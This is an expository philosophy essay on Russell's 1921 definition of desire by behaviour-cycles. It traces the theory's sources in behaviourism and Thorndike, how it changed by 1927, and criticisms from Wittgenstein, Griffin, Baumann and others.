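# Defining Desire by Behaviour: Behaviour-Cycles, Impractical Wishes and the Attribution of Goals

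## What would it mean to define desire by behaviour alone?

A desire is a state of wanting something, and philosophers call the thing wanted its object. Suppose Nora wants tea, to borrow an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The object of her desire is a cup of tea, or more exactly her drinking one, which has not happened yet and may never happen. Someone with this desire will usually get up and fill the kettle, keep thinking about tea, feel pleased at the prospect of drinking it, and grumble if the tin is empty. Philosophers disagree about which of these things is the desire and which merely tend to accompany it. Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, finds three main answers among those who want an account that fits natural science: what matters is that desires lead to action, that they involve pleasure, or that they open us to learning from rewards. The theory based on action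 has the most adherents.

The British logician and philosopher Bertrand Russell (1921), in *The Analysis of Mind*, gave an especially blunt definition of desire by behaviour alone. On his account, to desire a thing is to be partway through a course of behaviour that continues until the thing arrives. Nora's desire for tea shows in her fidgeting, walking to the kitchen and boiling the kettle, all of which stop once she has drunk the tea. She need not have thought of tea at any point. If Russell is right, someone watching her from across the room could find out what she wanted at least as well as Nora could, and possibly better.

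### Evidence and definition

Russell claims that Nora's desire for tea is nothing over and above a pattern in what she does. It is easy to agree too quickly by mistaking this for the weaker claim that behaviour is our evidence for desire: we find out that Nora wants tea by seeing her fill the kettle or hearing her ask for a cup. Evidence for something can be distinct from the thing itself. A nurse learns a patient's temperature by reading a thermometer, but the temperature would have been the same if the thermometer had broken.

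Hardly anyone disputes that behaviour is evidence of desire. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars thought that anyone who insists on testing psychological hypotheses against behaviour is a behaviourist in a loose sense, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* entry treats this as nearly inescapable, in science and in ordinary talk. The same entry explains why people go on to claim that behaviour defines desire. We learn to use words like "want" by noticing how people act in certain circumstances, so the conditions for using the word come to seem inseparable from the behaviour.

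The two claims have different implications when Nora stays in her chair. If behaviour is only evidence of desire, she may still want tea, though an onlooker would have no evidence of it. If behaviour is the desire, it is hard to see what her wanting tea could consist of, yet Russell already knew in 1918 of wishes that prompt no activity at all. The claims also differ over whether wanting tea can cause Nora to get up, as we would ordinarily say it does. Braddon-Mitchell (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic*, considers this causal problem the most telling objection to any definition of the mind by behaviour. If Brad's jealousy just is his tendency to act jealously, it cannot cause that tendency, since nothing causes itself.

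Russell partly accepted this consequence. He called desire a "convenient fiction", like force in mechanics, that lets us state certain laws of behaviour briefly. Nobody expects to find force in the solar system as another object alongside the planets. But Russell also held that a real cause, a feeling of discomfort, starts the movements, so Griffin (2015), in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, declines to call the theory fully behaviourist.

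### A method for psychology and a thesis about words

The word "behaviourism" needs similar care. The American psychologist John B. Watson (1913), in *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, used it for a research programme to make psychology an objective natural science. Its aim would be to predict and control behaviour, and it would no longer rely on introspection, the practice of observing and reporting on one's own mind.

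In one of Watson's laboratory examples, an experimenter feeds an animal when it goes to one coloured light and punishes it when it goes to another, until it reliably goes to the light that brings food. A traditional psychologist then asks whether the animal sees two colours, as a person would, or only two greys of different brightness. Watson wanted to ask instead whether the animal was responding to a difference in wavelength or intensity, which further experiments could settle. He wanted to test people in the same way and report the results in the same terms. He wrote "I confess I do not know" about whether a purely mental world would be left over once psychologists had finished, and he declined to pursue the question because it led into metaphysics.

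Unlike Watson's method, analytical behaviourism includes an account of what it is to want something, because it is a thesis about the meaning of mental words. Braddon-Mitchell illustrates it with the sentence "Janet desires ice cream", which on this view means only that Janet will usually go after ice cream if nothing else gets in the way. A psychologist can follow Watson's rules in the laboratory and still think this thesis false, so the success of his rule that data must be publicly observable does not support it. Gallistel (1998), in *Behaviourism, methodological and scientific*, reports that almost all experimental psychologists accept that rule but have largely lost faith in Watson's stricter programme, which allowed only laws connecting stimuli with responses and left out such things as memory and motivation.

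Russell does not fit neatly on either side. His proposal is better read as a reform, an account of what desire turns out to be when we study it scientifically. He offered definitions, so he was doing more than recommending a method. But he did not think he was reporting what people already mean by "desire", since he said that the truth about it required "an almost complete reversal of the ordinary unreflecting opinion".

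Russell came to this theory through an interest in logic. A pacifist, he spent some months of 1918 in Brixton Prison, and the list of books he kept there, which Hatfield (2022) summarises in *Russell and Behaviorism*, includes works by Watson and several other American psychologists, and one each by Freud and Jung. In a letter to his brother that July, Russell (1918), in *Brixton Letter 34*, explained that he had wanted to study behaviourism because he needed a workable theory of judgment, of what happens when someone takes something to be true. The letter's editors add that he changed his mind while in prison and decided that a theory of the mind ought to start from desire. Watson could not help him much with desire. Griffin points out that behaviourists tended to scorn the notion as unscientific, and concludes that the theory was very much Russell's own.

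### Hoping for rain and expecting rain

Russell wanted to overturn a view that he thought common sense would readily accept. On this view, someone who says "I hope it will rain" and someone who says "I expect it will rain" both have an image of rain in mind, and they differ only in their feeling towards it. The imagined thing comes first, then the feeling of wanting it, and that feeling causes whatever discomfort or action follows. Nora thinks of tea, wants it, and so goes to the kitchen.

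Scholars disagree about whose view this is, as Najjar explains in *Russell's criticisms of "the common-sense view of desire"*. Anthony Kenny thought the target was David Hume, and David Pears thought it was Russell's own view in his 1918 lectures. Najjar finds a closer match in the Austrian philosophers Franz Brentano and Alexius Meinong, who held that every mental state is conscious and directed at an object. Russell attacks both of them at the start of the same book. But Russell claimed to be describing what ordinary people think, and Najjar concludes that this description is a straw man, since ordinary people readily accept that someone may not know what he wants.

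Najjar has a point about consciousness. One of Russell's own illustrations of hidden desire is the everyday remark that so-and-so "does not know his own motives", which people would hardly say if common sense ruled out hidden desires. The charge is weaker against the part of the view that matters most for defining desire. Ordinary talk does suppose that a desire is *for* something before anyone acts on it, and that is the claim Russell denies. Najjar allows that the criticism applies to several philosophers of Russell's day who held the same view.

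Russell conceded that logic alone could not refute the common-sense view. But he thought that facts drawn from animals and psychoanalysis made it steadily less plausible, until it became easier to drop it and start again.

### What animals show

We all think we can tell roughly what an animal wants by watching it. A hungry animal is restless. It goes to places where it has often found food, sniffs and peers about, and when it gets near enough to food, goes straight there and eats. Then its whole manner changes, and it may lie down and sleep. Most people would say they infer a state of mind from the restless searching and use it to predict the rest, but Russell thought this inference was unnecessary. We can say that the animal has been acting in the way we call "hungry", and that it will probably go on doing so until it finds food or something such as fear interrupts it. This lets us predict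 just as well without assuming anything about a mind we cannot observe.

Instinct gave Russell a second reason to define desire without referring to the mind. A bird building its first nest cannot plausibly know that there will be eggs, let alone that they will hatch. Yet its actions fit together as well as if it had planned them. He argued that if a bird can build a nest without thinking of the goal, an animal's search for food does not by itself show that it has food in mind either.

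This applies to Nora only if people resemble birds in the relevant way, and Russell argued that they do. He found no wide gap in structure or behaviour anywhere between single-celled creatures and human beings, so he thought a wide mental gap unlikely. He saw that this continuity could be used either to credit animals with something like the human mind or to try out on human beings the simpler explanations that suffice for animals. Russell preferred the latter because familiarity misleads us about ourselves, and because we don't mind whether animals are virtuous. He added that this preference was a matter of degree. Someone who starts from the human case and sees a dog's excitement at the door as something like his own wanting is not obviously mistaken. Najjar makes much the same reply on behalf of common sense, which credits animals with minds by analogy with our own.

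### What patients show

People, unlike birds, can say what they want, so Russell needed a reason not to rely on what they say. He found one in psychoanalysis. In the cases that interested him, a person claims to want one thing and to be acting to get it, while an observer sees that the actions are likely to bring about something quite different and usually less creditable. Psychoanalysts side with the observer, and Russell thought they were right.

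Russell's example was punishment. We have an impulse to hurt people we hate. We come to believe that they are wicked and that punishment will reform them, and this belief lets us act on the impulse while thinking we want to lead sinners to repentance. As evidence, Russell cited the criminal law, which he thought had always been more severe than a real wish to reform criminals would have made it.

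Russell thought that "self-deception", the natural label for this, was often a myth, because it implies that people once saw their own vindictiveness and then hid it. Most of them, he wrote, had simply never noticed it, and had no more need to hide such impulses from themselves than to hide the exponential theorem. We discover our own motives in the same way as other people's, by observing what we do and working out what desire could have prompted it. Russell cited Watson's 1916 article *The Psychology of Wish Fulfilment* for this reading of unconscious desire. *The Psychology of Wish Fulfilment* treats Freud's repressed wishes as "reaction tendencies" that a person need never have put into words. Watson saw little reason to go on calling them wishes, but Russell kept the word and changed its definition.

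A case in Watson's article shows both how much an observer can infer from behaviour and the limits of that inference. A woman on her way to meet three friends at a station stopped to buy flowers for each of them, but came out of the shop with only two bouquets. Watson asked her why she disliked the third friend so much. She was embarrassed, and later admitted that this friend had been a thorn in her flesh for years. Watson had correctly inferred her dislike from her behaviour, but her admission makes the story convincing. Without it, a reader might put the missing bouquet down to absent-mindedness.

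Najjar reports a more general objection that the philosopher C. D. Broad raised in the 1920s. Broad accused Russell of confusing the use of introspection to learn *what* one wants, such as tea or revenge, with its use to learn what sort of thing wanting *is*. The man who sincerely believes that he punishes for the sinner's good is wrong about what he wants, but he may still be right to think of wanting as a state of mind with an object. Freud's followers accepted the same cases and concluded that the real desire was in a part of the mind that the patient refused to look at. Russell allowed that this supposition often works without obvious difficulty. He found it harder to believe as analysts went deeper into instinct, where the alleged wishes look less and less like anything a person could consciously want. That is a fair reason to doubt the Freudian picture, but it doesn't settle what should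 replace it.

### From the test to the definition

Russell first claims that "actions alone must be the test of the desires of animals". He then takes what he calls "an easy step" to the conclusion that a desire is only a characteristic of some stretches of the animal's behaviour. As it stands, the step is invalid, because actions alone might be the test of something that is not itself an action. For example, fossils and other traces are our only test of what dinosaurs were like, even though dinosaurs were not characteristics of those traces.

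The premise is also open to question. McGinn notes in *Behaviorism Re-Refuted* that being observable and being behaviour are separate ideas, so we might know mental states by observation even if they are not behaviour. Russell's own second lecture lists an animal's physiological processes among the things we can observe from outside. If a physiologist traced hunger to some condition of the nervous system, we would have another test for hunger besides action, and a rival candidate for what hunger is.

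Even if we grant the premise, the argument needs another to get from the test to the definition. One possibility is verificationism, the doctrine that a statement's meaning lies in the observations that would show it to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on behaviourism identifies this doctrine as the foundation of analytical behaviourism. If only the dog's behaviour could ever verify "the dog is hungry", then the sentence means only that the dog behaves in that way, and the definition follows from the test.

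But Russell could not consistently accept so strong a principle. Hatfield sets out a passage from a 1919 paper in which Russell discussed toothache. A dentist cannot feel the patient's pain and has to rely on outward signs, such as decay in the tooth and what the patient says. Russell still insisted that a toothache is a private sensation, distinct from these signs, and that our knowledge of such sensations is perfectly respectable. By the same reasoning, even if an onlooker can detect hunger only through behaviour, it does not follow that hunger is that behaviour.

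Russell's own premise was weaker. In his prison notes, which Griffin quotes, he observed that we say animals desire things on the strength of what they do, and added, "therefore simplicity suggests that they might be defined by behaviour". If two accounts of desire fit the facts equally well, on this view, we should prefer the one that assumes less. This rule is sensible, and it does not imply that a toothache is just groaning, because toothaches are among the facts that an account has to fit. It cannot prove that desire is a feature of behaviour, but it gives us a reason to try the definition and keep it if it works. Russell seems to have seen this, since he extended the account to human beings only on the condition that it first proved satisfactory for animals. Simplicity would be no reason to accept a behavioural definition that named the wrong object or missed some desires altogether.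 Whether the definition succeeds therefore depends on its details, and on whether the result that ends a stretch of behaviour is reliably what the creature wanted.

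## How does Russell's definition by behaviour-cycles work?

In the third lecture of *The Analysis of Mind*, Russell first defines a "behaviour-cycle" as a series of voluntary or reflex movements by an animal which tends to cause a certain result. It continues until it does so, unless death, an accident or a new behaviour-cycle interrupts it. The purpose of the cycle is the result that brings it to an end, normally by "a condition of temporary quiescence", or rest. The animal desires that purpose while the cycle is in progress. Russell was "very anxious" that readers attach no other ideas to the words "purpose" and "desire".

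This reverses the usual order of explanation. We normally say that a dog searches because it wants food. Russell picks out the search first, looks for what ends it, and only then says what the dog wanted.

Suppose a dog that has not eaten since morning gets up, paces about, sniffs around the kitchen and returns to the corner where its bowl usually stands. These movements tend to lead to food, so a behaviour-cycle has begun and the dog now desires food. It finds a crust and eats it but keeps sniffing, so the purpose of the cycle is more than a mouthful. It then finds a full bowl, empties it, lies down and sleeps. Eating enough is the purpose, and the sleep is only the rest that normally follows. If thunder had sent the dog under the table before it reached the bowl, a new cycle would have interrupted the first, but the dog would still have desired food until then.

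Any food would have satisfied this dog, but Russell also allows for more definite purposes. The sight of one particular piece of meat can start a cycle that ends only when the animal eats that piece. But every desire lasts only as long as the activity, so the definition does not cover a dog that is lying still and would get up if someone opened a tin.

### Rivers, falls and stolen peas

Russell thought two features broadly distinguish these cycles from the motions of dead matter. The actions are appropriate for producing a certain result, and they continue until they have produced it. He warned that neither feature is a strict test, because dead matter shows both to some extent, many animal movements show neither, and plants come somewhere in between.

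Russell's formal definition drops the word "appropriate" and requires only that the movements "tend" to cause the result. Griffin argues that Russell was entitled to claim only a tendency. We usually call behaviour appropriate because it is morally acceptable or because it is a rational means to an end, and Russell can have meant neither. Behaviour can also be appropriate to a kind of creature, as feeding the young on regurgitated food is for birds but not for people. But Griffin thinks that Russell, who rejected natural kinds and natural necessity, could accept this only as a claim about what such creatures are likely to do. On this reading, the dog's pacing belongs to a food-seeking cycle because pacing of that sort probably leads to food. The purpose of this particular cycle, however, is whatever actually ends it, even if such cycles usually produce something else.

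A river arguably has both marks. Its water keeps moving until it reaches the sea, or a hollow that it cannot leave without going uphill, so we might say that the river desires the sea. Russell says we don't because the laws of physics account for the water's behaviour. He adds that if we knew more about animals, we might stop attributing desires to them too, since physics and chemistry might explain their movements.

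This is awkward, because if a desire is just a pattern in behaviour, finding out what produces the pattern should not make the desire go away. The dog would still search, eat and settle after a physiologist had traced every nerve impulse. Russell seems to be explaining when people are inclined to talk of desire, rather than when an animal has one. By the end of the lecture he has a better way of excluding the river, which is to require that the special properties of nervous tissue play a part in causing the movements. A river has no nerves, however much or little we know about it. But this condition concerns what goes on inside the body, so someone who can see only the movements cannot check it directly.

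An animal falling off a cliff has nerves, and it may struggle desperately all the way down. If the fall kills it, its restless movement is followed by complete stillness, yet nobody supposes that it wanted to hit the ground. Russell gives two reasons for denying that it had this desire. First, the fall is obviously mechanical, because the animal's centre of gravity moves just as it would if the animal were dead. He defines an "accident" as an intervention of this kind, in which purely physical laws cause mechanical movements. Second, an animal that survives a fall tends not to repeat the experience.

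Griffin replies that a bungee jumper's centre of gravity also moves like a dead body's, although the jumper means to jump. Russell could say that the drop belongs to a longer cycle that began when the jumper walked to the edge. That seems right, but then we cannot pick out accidents by mechanical movement alone, because we first have to know which longer cycle the movement belongs to.

Interruptions cause a different problem. Russell imagines a bird on its way to eat some peas when a boy employed to guard them frightens it off. The bird desired the peas while it was flying towards them, even though it never got any. We can say this with some confidence because other birds have reached other peas. If the boy stopped every bird, we would have much less evidence. Russell accepted that frequent interruptions may make the cycles almost unrecognisable, and that for a casual observer the difference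 between animals and dead matter is one of degree.

### The push of discomfort

This does not explain what starts a cycle. Russell thought that an impulse does, and he called desire in its primitive form "a push, not a pull". He admitted that the usual view of desire looks strongest here, because it is natural to suppose that the thought of food sets a hungry animal moving. But he pointed again to the nesting bird, whose mating, nest-building, laying, sitting and feeding of the young he treated as one long behaviour-cycle. He argued that the bird cannot foresee the end the first time, so it must have an impulse to each act as it comes.

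To explain what drives behaviour, Russell announced that he was "abandoning momentarily the standpoint of behaviourism". Human hunger begins with an uncomfortable feeling, which makes us reluctant to sit still, more sensitive to savoury smells and drawn to any food nearby. This may go on for some time before we tell ourselves that we are hungry. People absorbed in a book or a conversation may eat without noticing, yet they still stop when their hunger has gone. Russell thought that consciousness mostly observes this process. He compared the orders it does give to those of a wise parent, who asks only for what the children would have done anyway.

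Russell distinguished discomfort from pain, citing the neurologist Henry Head's observation that tickling the sole of someone's foot causes discomfort without hurting. He took discomfort to be a property of a sensation rather than a separate item in the mind. He could not decide whether this property was a felt quality or consisted only in what the sensation causes, so he defined it by its effects, which exist on either view. A sensation or other mental occurrence is uncomfortable if it stimulates movements that tend to bring about a change that ends it. It is pleasant if it stimulates no movement, or only movements that tend to prolong it. Nora's dry throat is uncomfortable because it gets her up to make tea, and the taste of the tea is pleasant because it keeps her sipping.

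These definitions keep even the theory's account of inner states close to behaviour, but they have strange results. Taken literally, they make any sensation that prompts no movement a pleasure. The sight of a blank wall would usually be a pleasure, and so would a misery so heavy that the sufferer just lies there. The definitions also make it true by definition that discomfort moves us to act, since a sensation that did not move us would not be uncomfortable. Russell's factual claim is that desires begin with discomfort.

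Airaksinen (2019), in *Vagaries of Desire*, doubts that all desires begin with discomfort. Someone who wants an ice cream may not mind being without one and may just find the thought of eating it tempting. Russell could reply that the craving must be uncomfortable in his sense, because it sends the person to the shop and stops once the ice cream is eaten. But a tempting thought of ice cream might do the same, and it would then count as a push from discomfort. The reply saves the theory, but it makes it hard to see what would count as being pulled by the thing desired.

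Discomfort drives the behaviour, but Russell does not say that we desire relief from it. Airaksinen considers this unintuitive, because it means that a man with an itch desires to scratch, which is only his means of feeling better. But it sounds right for Nora, who wants tea and would be surprised to hear that she had only wanted her throat to stop feeling dry.

### The debt to Thorndike

Russell modelled his definitions of discomfort and pleasure on those of Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist who shut cats in cages with food outside and recorded how they learned to get out. Thorndike called a state of affairs satisfying if the animal does nothing to avoid it and often acts to attain or preserve it. Hatfield notes that Thorndike's definitions do not refer to "mental occurrences". Russell added these, so he was less of a behaviourist than Thorndike on this point.

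He also adopted Thorndike's Law of Effect, which states that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in a given situation if satisfaction closely follows it. Watson hoped to explain learning without this law. He reasoned that a caged animal always makes the successful movement before it gets out, but makes each useless movement on only about half of its attempts, so the successful one gets more practice. Hatfield reports Russell's objection that on this theory the animal should not improve until after its second trial, but it already does better on the second. Some of Watson's own results, which Russell (1927) quotes in *Philosophy* (better known by its British title, *An Outline of Philosophy*), fit the objection. Nineteen hungry rats in a maze with food outside took an average of more than seventeen minutes on the first trial, a little over seven on the second and about thirty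 seconds on the thirtieth.

### Knowing what one wants

For Russell, a desire is conscious when it comes with a true belief about its purpose. If Nora thinks she wants tea, and drinking it settles her, her desire was conscious. If the tea leaves her restless and she settles only when a friend rings, she unconsciously desired company. She was wrong about what would end her discomfort, but she need not have hidden her desire from herself. Russell thought that people can learn such things only from experience. They seldom make mistakes about hunger, because it is common and simple, but those with little or no experience of sex are often wrong about what they want from it. Civilised life adds to the confusion, because we hold back many of our impulses and never find out where they would have led.

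Airaksinen tests this use of "unconscious" on a man whose headache comes from brain cancer. The man sends for a medicine man, whose dance he believes will cure him, but only surgery would help. Airaksinen considers several possible unconscious desires, including a desire to give the medicine man money, and concludes that Russell never makes the idea clear. Taken literally, Russell's text implies that the man unconsciously desires the operation, because it would bring him rest. Yet nothing the man does tends to bring about an operation. Russell assumes that the result our movements tend to cause will also be the one that calms us, but these results can differ when we act on a false belief.

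False beliefs about what we want can also create new desires. Believing that we want something we do not have is usually uncomfortable, so the belief starts to drive our behaviour. Russell's example is a man whose lover has jilted him and wounded his vanity. His natural impulse is revenge, but he is too vain to admit how badly he is hurt and too sure of his own humanity to accept so crude a wish. He feels an aimless restlessness, decides that he wants to travel round the world, and goes. When he is sleepy or drunk, he says things calculated to hurt the woman who left him. The East disappoints him. Then he hears that someone has jilted her in turn. He believes that he feels sincere sympathy, and suddenly finds tropical islands and Chinese art far more delightful than before.

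Russell calls the wish to travel a secondary desire. It is real because it influences what the man does, but fulfilling it does not thoroughly satisfy him while the primary desire for revenge remains. The story is persuasive largely because the news arrives. If it had never come, the drunken remarks and the long disappointment would have been the only outward signs of a wish for revenge. Russell would then have had to say what *would* have brought the man peace, but his definition of purpose mentions only the result that does end the cycle.

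Secondary desires also include desires for beliefs. Some things we want, such as universal admiration, we can't achieve by our own efforts, but we can get much of the satisfaction by believing that we have them or will have them. Russell thought that vanity, optimism and religion arise in this way, and that such beliefs have done much to hide what desire is really like.

### Two definitions in one lecture

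At the end of the lecture, Russell uses "desire" to mean "the initial mental occurrence involving discomfort", which sets off the search. It is a desire for the state of affairs that brings quiescence. In his earlier definition for animals, desiring was something the dog did for as long as its search lasted.

Only the definition for animals is purely behavioural, and the difference matters for whether desires cause actions. A pang of hunger can cause a search, but being partway through the search cannot, any more than being halfway to Paris can cause the journey. The summary therefore avoids Braddon-Mitchell's objection to analytical behaviourism. But Russell has to give up the idea that a desire is nothing but a characteristic of a series of actions, because an observer can watch the whole search without observing the pang.

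Under both definitions, the pang is still a desire for food because it starts a cycle that food ends, whether or not the pang includes a picture of food. Both also tie desire to movement, since an occurrence counts as uncomfortable only if it stimulates movement. Treating desire as something mental therefore does not by itself account for wishes that lead to no action.

Anthony Kenny, whose critique Griffin cites, described the theory as a mixture of behaviourist and empiricist elements, with feelings as the empiricist part. Griffin thinks Russell was sensible to admit feelings, and images too, because their existence was too evident to deny. In *A Study of Russell's Theory of Desire*, Najjar (1986) argues that the account is mainly behaviouristic for animals, but that human desire involves beliefs, which behaviour alone cannot adequately explain, and that introspection helps to identify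 the feelings. Najjar judges the theory adequate for animals and simple human desires, but thinks it needs considerable elaboration for complicated conscious ones. It may be more useful to separate what a desire is from what it is a desire for. By the end of the lecture, Russell is no longer a behaviourist about the desire itself, but he still uses the course of behaviour to determine its object.

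### Before and after 1921

Russell was not always confident that he could explain desire without thoughts of absent things. In his 1919 paper "On Propositions", which Hatfield discusses, he granted that most action might be explicable in physical terms, but it seemed to him impossible to explain all action without "images of absent objects". He warned that anyone who rejected this view would have to "explain away all desire". Hatfield explains that the natural thought behind this warning is that someone can want an absent thing because an image of it is present in the mind and arouses the desire.

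Russell was evidently undecided that year. Griffin finds a brief version of the behavioural theory in the same paper, and a fuller one, in much the same words as the 1921 lecture, in the article "The Anatomy of Desire". The finished theory still includes images, which the closing summary lists with sensations, beliefs and emotions among the things that can start a cycle. But a cycle that starts with an image of rain is not necessarily a desire for rain, because the object of the desire still depends on what ends the cycle.

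In 1927 Russell kept the spirit of his earlier theory of desire, but his early chapter on animal learning defines desire differently. Najjar treats the two theories as the same. In that chapter, Russell objects that Thorndike's law mentions satisfaction, which nobody can observe in an animal. He proposes to turn the law into a definition: an animal desires a situation when it tends to repeat acts that have led to that situation. A rat desires cheese because, once a turning has led it to cheese, it tends to take that turning again. Russell then restates the law as the claim that there *are* situations of this kind, which observation could have shown to be false. This answers the objection that his definition makes the law empty because "satisfying" would just mean whatever animals repeat.

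The new definition relies on repetition, which in 1921 was only a supporting reason for denying that the falling animal wanted to fall. It no longer matters whether the rat rests after eating. The result also does not have to be good for the animal. Russell mentions moths that seek flames and men who seek drink. But the definition needs behaviour from more than one occasion. Griffin, discussing the falling animal, describes a mountaineer who wants to be the first to climb a certain peak. If the climb succeeds, nobody can repeat the achievement, so a tendency to repeat whatever led to it is a poor guide to what the mountaineer wanted.

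Later in the book, Russell returns to desire from the introspective side, and his description is much closer to his 1921 account. Discomfort leads to various activities, which continue until the state of affairs changes, some other interest distracts the animal, or "fatigue supervenes". Fatigue is a sensible addition to the 1921 list of interruptions, since an exhausted animal that gives up also comes to rest.

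Russell's example of a conscious desire is Demosthenes, who wanted to become a great orator. The desire starts as a mere tendency, common in children, to do whatever seems likely to impress companions. Demosthenes tries things out like a rat in a maze. Wrong turnings bring derision, and right ones bring "a brief nibble at the cheese of admiration". By observing himself, he arrives at the formula "I want to be admired", and the desire becomes conscious. He can now use what he knows to pursue admiration, and by association he comes to desire the means too, including hard training in oratory. Russell insists that Demosthenes is "still pushed from behind", even though it seems to him that the goal attracts him.

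Russell had not become a stricter behaviourist in the meantime. He recalled that a dentist once injected him with adrenaline, which made him turn pale and tremble and made his heart beat violently. He was not afraid, because he knew there was nothing to fear, so he would not identify fear with its bodily symptoms. He was less cautious about desire. He held that the behaviouristic account covers far more cases than the introspective one, and that Freud's unconscious desires exist only as ways of behaving.

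Russell later changed his mind about the object of a primitive desire. Under his 1921 definitions, a bird building its first nest already desires the result that will end the cycle, namely fully grown young, even though it has no idea that it will have any. In 1927 he writes that desires begin as "blind tendencies to certain kinds of activity", and that only experience, memory and association give them objects. On this later view, the bird has an urge to build but does not yet desire anything in particular.

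## Does the event that ends a search show what was sought?

Under Russell's 1921 definition, a searching creature wanted whatever brought its movements to a stop. The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had studied with Russell at Cambridge, objected that this leads to absurd results. Suppose I want to eat an apple, and someone punches me in the stomach so hard that I lose my appetite. The punch ended my search, so the definition seems to imply that I wanted the punch.

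Griffin traces the remark to *Philosophical Remarks*, where Wittgenstein does not name his target, though Griffin has little doubt that it is Russell. Wittgenstein did name Russell in the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to students in the 1930s, and used a gentler example there. People sometimes say "I wished for an apple but a pear has satisfied me". As Russell uses "wish", this makes no sense, because if the pear satisfied me, I must have been wishing for a pear.

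The *Blue Book* applies the same reasoning to expectation. If we call a tension "expecting B to come" because B's coming relieves it, nobody can know what they expect until it happens. Russell would have accepted part of this, since he thought people learn from experience what they want and often get it wrong. But the objection also applies where nobody is confused. When Nora orders tea in a café, the waiter knows what to bring before anyone has seen what will settle her. A follower of Russell might say the waiter relies on what has settled other customers who asked for tea. Yet if he brings coffee by mistake, and she likes it well enough to stop looking round for him, he has still brought the wrong drink.

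### Fulfilling a desire and quieting it

These examples depend on a distinction that Baumann spells out in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*. A desire is fulfilled when what the person wants comes true. It is satisfied when the person feels pleased or relieved. It may also stop, as when someone gives up hope of spaghetti carbonara tonight and no longer wants it. Annie wants a ham sandwich, eats one and is still hungry, so her desire is fulfilled but she is not satisfied. A cheese sandwich might have satisfied her without fulfilling her desire. Wittgenstein's pear satisfies a desire without fulfilling it, and his punch does neither. Russell's definition covers only the quieting of a desire and does not distinguish a pleasant quieting from one caused by a punch.

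One of Russell's favourite kinds of case has another reading. When tea left Nora restless and only a friend's call settled her, on Russell's account she had unconsciously wanted company. But perhaps she wanted tea, got it, found that it did not help, and then enjoyed a call she had not been wanting. Her behaviour that afternoon fits both explanations. On Russell's definition, the first is correct simply because the call came last.

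Baumann thinks Russell could deal with the punch by requiring that the ending be pleasant, or at least relieve the original discomfort, and that the creature's own behaviour, prompted by that discomfort, bring about the relief. The punch was not pleasant, and my looking for an apple did not cause it. The second requirement also excludes relief that comes by luck. If a falling branch happens to scratch my itchy elbow, I feel better, but not because of anything the itch made me do.

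The causal requirement does not rule out the case of the pear. Someone who wishes for an apple goes to the kitchen hungry, finds a pear and enjoys it. His search caused his relief, but the pear was not what he had wished for. The requirement is also harder to state than it looks. Baumann borrows a case from the American philosopher Donald Davidson, in which Abe wants to kill Kay while they are out climbing. Wanting this makes Abe so nervous that he loses his grip on the rope, and Kay falls to his death. Abe's desire caused the death by making him slip, yet he did not let go on purpose. To distinguish the slip from a murder, we seem to need the idea of acting with an intention, which Russell was trying to do without.

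Baumann still holds that rational people who believe they want something also believe that getting it would be at least somewhat satisfying. It would be very odd to say "I want to eat an apple but that won't satisfy me" and mean that it would not satisfy me at all. A reluctant drug addict may believe that he wants the drug and that taking it will, all things considered, leave him more dissatisfied than satisfied, but Baumann counts this as irrational. The link between wanting and satisfaction leaves a role for Russell's point about learning, because experience of what satisfies us shapes what we come to want. But this link connects two beliefs, one about what we want and one about what would satisfy us. It therefore holds only for creatures that have beliefs about their own desires, and we cannot use it to work out what a hungry dog is after.

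### The dog in the coal-cellar

In *Theory of Knowledge*, written in 1913, Russell used much the same argument against the American philosopher William James that Wittgenstein later used against Russell. James wanted to explain knowledge by what our ideas lead to. On his account, my idea of my dog amounts to knowledge of the real dog if it can lead me through a chain of experiences that ends in perceiving a "jumping, barking, hairy body". Russell imagined setting off for the next street, hoping to find his dog there. On the way he falls into a coal-cellar, where the dog has also fallen. He has found the dog, but, he wrote, "it cannot be said that I knew where he was".

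Griffin thinks that Russell was making a deeper point than one about lucky guesses. To exclude the coal-cellar case, James would have to separate the results that a person intends from those that merely happen. That would take a theory of desire, and Russell implied that James would struggle to provide one while describing the mind only in terms of causes and effects. Eight years later, Russell published a theory of desire in those terms. Griffin turns the example against this theory by supposing that the dog is not in the cellar. The fall still ends Russell's search, so the theory seems to imply that he wanted to fall into a cellar.

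It is puzzling that Russell did not anticipate this objection. Griffin rejects the explanation that Russell, when writing about desire, had forgotten an argument he had used about knowledge, because the 1918 prison notes discuss the two together. Griffin's best guess is that Russell thought the details of his definition protected him. The definition refers to what a cycle *tends* to cause and allows for interruption by death, accident or another cycle, so Russell could say that searches for apples do not tend to end in punches, or that the punch was only an interruption.

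### What a search tends to cause

Russell defined the cycle by what it tends to cause but the purpose by what actually ends it. Griffin lets him match the two definitions by making the purpose whatever result *tends* to end a cycle of that kind. But punches in the stomach also tend to end searches for apples, as Griffin remarks in a footnote, so Russell needs a result that such searches usually lead to and that usually stops them. Finding an apple meets both conditions, while punches and coal-cellars meet only the second.

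This handles the original examples if we already know which searches to count. Anyone who estimates the probability of a single event also has to decide which cases to count. Nora's chance of finding an apple depends on whether we compare her with everyone who looks for apples, with people who look for them in autumn or with people who look for them in a famine. Philosophers of probability call these groups reference classes and have no agreed rule for choosing between them. A statistician can at least start with people who are looking for apples. Russell cannot, because on the repaired theory a search counts as a search for apples only if searches of that kind tend to end in apples, so he needs the probability to pick out the class from which he would calculate it.

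Perhaps Russell could pick out the class in another way, such as by what triggers the behaviour. Baumann points out that Russell needs to mention the trigger anyway, since going into a bank will end the efforts of both someone escaping a storm and someone avoiding a chatty neighbour. This seems promising for a hungry dog. We could collect the searches of dogs that have gone twelve hours without food and see how they end, without mentioning what the dogs were after. David Pears, another of Russell's critics, thought that the theory fitted hunger, sex and similar needs best.

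Griffin doubts that the theory fits even these in human beings, because people pursue them in so many ways. Brushing one's teeth and talking pretentiously about postmodernism can both be steps towards sex, but people also do both for other reasons. The theory might work for stereotyped movements, such as a dog's habit of turning round and round before it lies down. But while this tends to flatten grass outdoors, dogs also do it indoors, where it tends to damage the carpet, and Griffin would not say that damaging the carpet is his dog's purpose. Animals also tend to rest after such movements whether or not the movements have achieved anything, so the rest does not show that the animal has got what it sought.

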